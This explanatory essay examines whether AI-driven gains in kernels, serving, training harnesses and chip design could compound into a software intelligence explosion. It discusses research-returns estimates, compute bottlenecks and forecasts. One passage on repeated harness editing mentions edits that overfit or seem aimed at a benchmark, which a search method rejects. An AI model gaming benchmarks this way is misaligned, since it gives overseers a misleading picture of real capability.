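The easy gains from optimizing kernels for a given chip run out. Agarwal and colleagues tried 12 tile configurations on each of nine AI-written kernels, which made the set only 1.2% faster overall. For seven of the nine, the model's original choice was already the best or within 2% of it. They also asked a model to speed up 11 working kernels, and two rounds produced no overall gain, even though at least one kernel could still be improved. It ran 67 times slower than the baseline, and the model returned it unchanged. Long searches with many agents do better, as CompoundingKernel did, so limited search is part of the problem.

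New hardware and new models create more kernel work. OpenAI says each new model family still needs its own kernels on Jalapeño. A team using Codex with GPT-Astra got three unplanned open-weight models running fast within two months, and AI-written versions of selected parts ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the expert-written ones. Such gains are repeatable, but they don't necessarily accumulate. A kernel that is 1.5 times as fast on this year's chip doesn't make next year's kernel 1.5 times as fast again. The gains may mostly keep the company from losing performance whenever it changes chips.

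Some architecture gains, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, grow as training runs get larger, without another discovery. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in compute for notable models at 4.1-fold a year and suggest that this growth may explain much of what looks like a steady stream of new algorithms. By their figures, mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but their gain relative to an ordinary Transformer of the same size stays at a factor of 2.

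The layers depend on one another. Faster kernels and more efficient serving free compute for larger runs, where a good architecture helps more and researchers are more likely to recognize it. A shortage of chips would therefore slow both the discovery and the use of new algorithms.

Of all the layers, the harness seems most likely to make the next gain easier, because the agent that benefits can also look for further improvements. However, AIDE²'s ignition test found no clear sign of this, and repeated editing can overfit a harness to its test tasks. According to Huxiu, RRSI, one of the search methods in the study of testing costs, tries to prevent overfitting by limiting how much each edit can change, rejecting edits that seem aimed at a benchmark, and deleting code that no longer helps enough to justify keeping it. This raised scores on outside benchmarks by up to 4.3 points compared with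 unrestricted editing. The method helps successive edits remain useful, but the result is not evidence that useful edits get easier to find.

### Chip design has a longer delay

AI also helps design chips, which limit the performance of every layer of software above them. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a heavily optimized matrix multiplication circuit for Google's TPU, removing unnecessary bits. The new circuit had to pass strict checks for correctness, since nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that the change would go into an upcoming TPU. A year later, apparently referring to the same circuit, the company still described the chip as next-generation. By then, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for TPU design.

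According to OpenAI figures in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), AI improved one of the Jalapeño chip's multiplication circuits by 56% over a human design, and the matrix unit became 10% smaller. In November, OpenAI announced that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware. Huxiu gives the company's best improvement as about 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area. These are good results for components that experts had already worked on, but they are much smaller than Jalapeño's overall advantage. The chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the NVIDIA systems in OpenAI's tests. Much of that advantage must come from human decisions, above all the decision to build a chip only for inference.

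OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. AI accounts for only part of the speedup, since OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own hardware and software engineers.

The nine months are only part of the project. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024. The chip taped out in late 2025 and was running Codex in early 2026, and OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of that year, about 30 months after design work began. If the nine-month stage would otherwise have taken 18 months, the whole project would have taken 39, so halving that stage made the project 1.3 times as fast. Even if an AI had designed the chip instantly, 21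 months of other work would have remained.

The chip also does little for training directly. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that it isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on NVIDIA and other suppliers. Jalapeño can still free other chips for training by taking over some serving.

### Small gains on very large fleets

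Google DeepMind argues that every efficiency gain saves a considerable amount because AI uses so much computing power. Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips at NVIDIA's prices. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy ten gigawatts of accelerators. A 1% efficiency gain across all ten would be equivalent to adding 100 megawatts, worth around $5 billion at the same price. The Berkeley searches for better serving algorithms cost at most $30 each in computing, so a company could afford a huge number of failed searches for one success on that scale.

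The effect on the pace of progress is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A company whose compute grows at that rate gets 1% more every four days anyway. The 1.13-fold kernel gain in the example is worth about 47 days of growth, and the 1.2-fold recipe gain is worth about 70 days for training. A company that finds such a gain keeps its lead of a few days or weeks, but the lead doesn't grow by itself.

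AI may also be finding things that people would have found a little later. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described using a model to further shrink chip components that humans had already optimized. Maginative reports that engineers would typically have found these improvements eventually, and that AI brought them forward by weeks or months. If engineers would have found the same 1% gain two months later, AI contributed two months of that gain, plus whatever the engineers did with the time saved.

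Chip design is a partial exception because it has deadlines. OpenAI could make major changes up to the day it froze the design. An improvement found a month after that would have had to wait for the second generation, so finding it a month earlier could add a year or more of use.

Small gains matter most if AI can keep finding them. A single 1% gain makes little difference, but an independent 1% gain every week would compound to 1.68-fold in a year, which is substantial even compared with the growth in hardware. Kernels and compilers probably can't sustain that pace for long on any one chip, because each gain brings them closer to the roofline, the limit set by the chip's compute and memory bandwidth. Training recipes and data might, but a 1% improvement there is often smaller than the random variation between two training runs, so confirming it could take more compute than it saves.

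## Could these gains add up to a fast takeoff?

A company that makes its software 1% more efficient every week improves quickly, but at a constant rate. In a fast takeoff, the rate would keep rising because each gain would help AI find the next one sooner. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating without more computing power or human researchers.

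The condition about computing power matters because chips take years to design and manufacture, while new software can often run across a data center the same day. If progress can accelerate on existing chips, it could become very fast. Otherwise, the growth of the chip supply limits the pace.

Automating AI research isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't follow if new ideas get harder to find or research runs short of some other input.

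### Why the returns to research matter

The returns parameter, r, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so r is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. So

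time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 1, twice as many researchers have twice as much work to do, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, so progress accelerates. The table uses an invented figure of six months for the first doubling.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
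|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 1.7 years |

An r only slightly above 1 therefore produces an explosion in the technical sense, but a fairly slow one at first. The example also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they would duplicate some of each other's work.

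### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates. Two come from the research organization Forethought, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote for Epoch AI, uses the number of published papers to measure research input.

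| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

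Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. The data are also poor. Counting papers on language models misses the research behind ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which the Transformer took from computer vision. Estimates based only on the staff and chips of AI companies leave out academic research, which Ho and Whitfill suspect has grown more slowly. If so, including it would raise the estimates of r.

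The underlying model may also be wrong. Economists designed it for economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a large enough workforce would produce almost instant progress. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, no matter how many researchers there are.

### What if AI can do only some of the research?

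The simple version of r assumes that AI can do every research task. It also treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. An intelligence explosion requires the returns to exceed 1 for both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover a growing number of tasks.

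To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After removing the part of this trend due to extra compute, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, far above the efficiency returns of 1.07.

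Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt an explosion.

### The compute bottleneck

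AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A common formula for combining the two inputs is

R = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is effective research input, L is research labor by people and AI, C is compute for experiments, and a sets the relative weight of labor. The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is positive, plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute. If ρ is negative, each input limits the usefulness of the other.

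When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows. With unlimited labor, the first term disappears and leaves

highest possible R = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × C

So the chips would still limit what even an infinite number of perfect researchers could achieve. The table shows how much R rises when labor grows and compute stays fixed, if both start at 1 and a is 0.5.

| Research labor | R if ρ = −0.4 | R if ρ = −0.2 | R if ρ = 0 |
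|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 23.6 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Near the ceiling, progress slows down, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research input has almost stopped growing.

Epoch AI researchers have argued that a software explosion would soon end, using an estimate for American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. But a shortage of compute can prevent an explosion even if ρ is 0, which imposes no ceiling on progress. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. If ρ is 0 and compute stays fixed, only the remaining third of the returns counts, which reduces their r for language models from 1.89 to about 0.63.

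### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labor and compute replace each other at AI companies. They gathered data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during that time, so they could see how much companies shifted from people to chips in response.

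The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). It is the percentage rise in compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A σ above 1 means compute and labor are substitutes, and a σ below 1 means they are complements.

Their first version counts raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute and the ceiling would disappear. The second counts near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that near-frontier experiments have become more expensive even though compute has become cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

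Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments effectively constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%.

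Whitfill has suggested that σ might start above 1 and later fall below it, so that an explosion begins and then fades.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) predates Whitfill and Wu's paper and responds mainly to the argument from manufacturing. In typical economic studies, the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, but an explosion would multiply AI labor by many powers of ten, so applying those studies' results to it is a huge extrapolation. Economists also find values of ρ closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganize their work around whatever is plentiful.

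Economic studies also account for additional workers but not for smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to imagine that everyone at their company was as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the quality of researchers may matter more than their number.

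Forethought also argues that research needs compute only to run experiments. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. Both inputs to research would then grow during an explosion, even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need no less compute if the company uses every efficiency gain to train a better model. Forethought replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. This is a good argument against treating near-frontier experiments as a strict limit. It would be weaker if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs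 rather than new ideas, as Gundlach and colleagues' work on the Transformer suggests.

Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In the table above, the two ends of this range give almost the same result with ten times the labor, but their results differ by a factor of more than 40 with a million times the labor. Limited compute might therefore do little to slow an explosion at first but stop it later.

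Data could run short too. Forethought replies that software progress doesn't require ever more data, because it already means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. That is reasonable as long as AI can keep finding such improvements. Cunningham and colleagues consider better filtering of pretraining data a one-time gain, but think AI could keep helping to build reinforcement learning environments.

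### Which layers loosen the bottleneck?

Faster kernels and better compilers raise effective C because the same chips can run more experiments. In the formula, doubling C doubles the ceiling on R. But a kernel running at 40% of its roofline can become at most 2.5 times as fast. Even if experiments spent all their time on such kernels, perfecting them would raise the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 only from 32 to 80. A better compiler can't add another factor of 2.5, because the same hardware limit applies.

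More efficient inference serving mainly raises L, because each chip can run more AI researchers. If labor is already plentiful, this gain helps only when the company moves the chips it saves to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Such a shift adds labor but, if nothing else changes, leaves less compute for experiments.

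Improvements to recipes and architectures have no known limit, and they can reduce the compute that every later experiment needs. This makes them the most promising way around the compute bottleneck. But the bottleneck also slows research more at these layers than at any other, because testing the improvements takes compute, and testing them convincingly may require near-frontier experiments.

### If AI automates the easy layers first

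Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which would cause temporary "growth spurts". Their example has two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1 / A = 1 / A₁ + 1 / A₂

A is overall efficiency, and AI improves only A₂. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. Raising A₂ to 10 increases A to 0.91, and even an infinite A₂ increases it only to 1. This is Amdahl's law again, so the feedback from AI weakens as AI gets better at its part.

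Suppose AI makes kernels, compilers and serving three times as efficient over two years, and they then reach their limits. If growth in the number of chips increases compute 2.6-fold each year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year during those two years and 2.6-fold a year afterward. While it lasted, the faster growth could easily look like the start of a fast takeoff. The efficiency gain would be permanent, but it would put progress only about 14 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

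The lasting effect depends on what researchers do with the time they save. If a third of a company's researchers had worked on those layers and all of them moved to recipes and architectures, the labor on recipes and architectures would rise by half. In Greenblatt's model, with compute unchanged, that would speed up software progress there by about 25%, which would be useful but not self-sustaining.

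A spurt could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where AI keeps getting better at optimizing algorithms but improves much less at skills that matter more to the wider economy. Scores on AI research benchmarks could then rise very quickly with little effect outside AI companies.

### If AI automates research judgment too

Better judgment about what to test would make each experiment more productive on average. Suppose one in 20 full-size tests leads to a useful improvement when people choose the tests, and one in five when AI does. The same chips would then produce four times as many improvements. This gain also has a limit, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

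Getting better at learning from small experiments may matter more. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of its largest one can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion occurs. But if AI kept getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments could keep growing without more chips.

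It is unclear how far AI can push this, because some problems and advantages appear only in large models. Tadepalli's estimates don't resolve the question either, because the model behind them counts superhuman judgment only as an efficiency gain on tasks that AI already does.

If AI took over research judgment, people would no longer be the bottleneck in any layer. Whether that led to a fast takeoff would depend on r and ρ, so full automation and a fast takeoff need separate forecasts.

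### Is AI progress already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how useful each improvement in AI would have to be for progress to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They put the first at about 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. So each one-point improvement would have to raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

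The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as their own estimates suggest, the gain is about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower still, because staff may overestimate their productivity and research also needs compute.

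But 9% is an average over more than a year of rapid change. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining itself, but they think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Fast takeoff, steady acceleration or a bottleneck

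Some forecasters expect a fast takeoff within a few years. Whitfill and Wu cite two influential examples by former OpenAI researchers. *Situational Awareness* projects superintelligence through recursive self-improvement by the end of the decade, and *AI 2027* projects it by 2027. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, though that degree of automation would not necessarily lead to a fast takeoff.

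Forethought is more cautious, giving a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defines a software explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. In the example with a six-month first doubling, that rise would take about 20 months even with an r of 2. For it to happen within a year, progress would already have to be much faster when the explosion began.

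Others expect AI to keep speeding up research without an explosion. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it could once do only occasionally, rather than superhuman at narrow ones. That prediction already looks doubtful for the most exposed layers, given Claude's results in speeding up training code, but research could still accelerate steadily if it is wrong. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This fits either view, because the doubling could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain.

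In a METR study from August 2025, before that finding, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, gave a median of 8%.

Those who expect bottlenecks to hold argue that even if AI does most of the research, the need for experiments, larger training runs or money will still limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues add political resistance, noting that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Such resistance would do little to stop a fast takeoff on existing chips, but it would matter a great deal if progress still depended on new ones.

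To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running a cheaper version of this experiment with AI agents instead of human researchers, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
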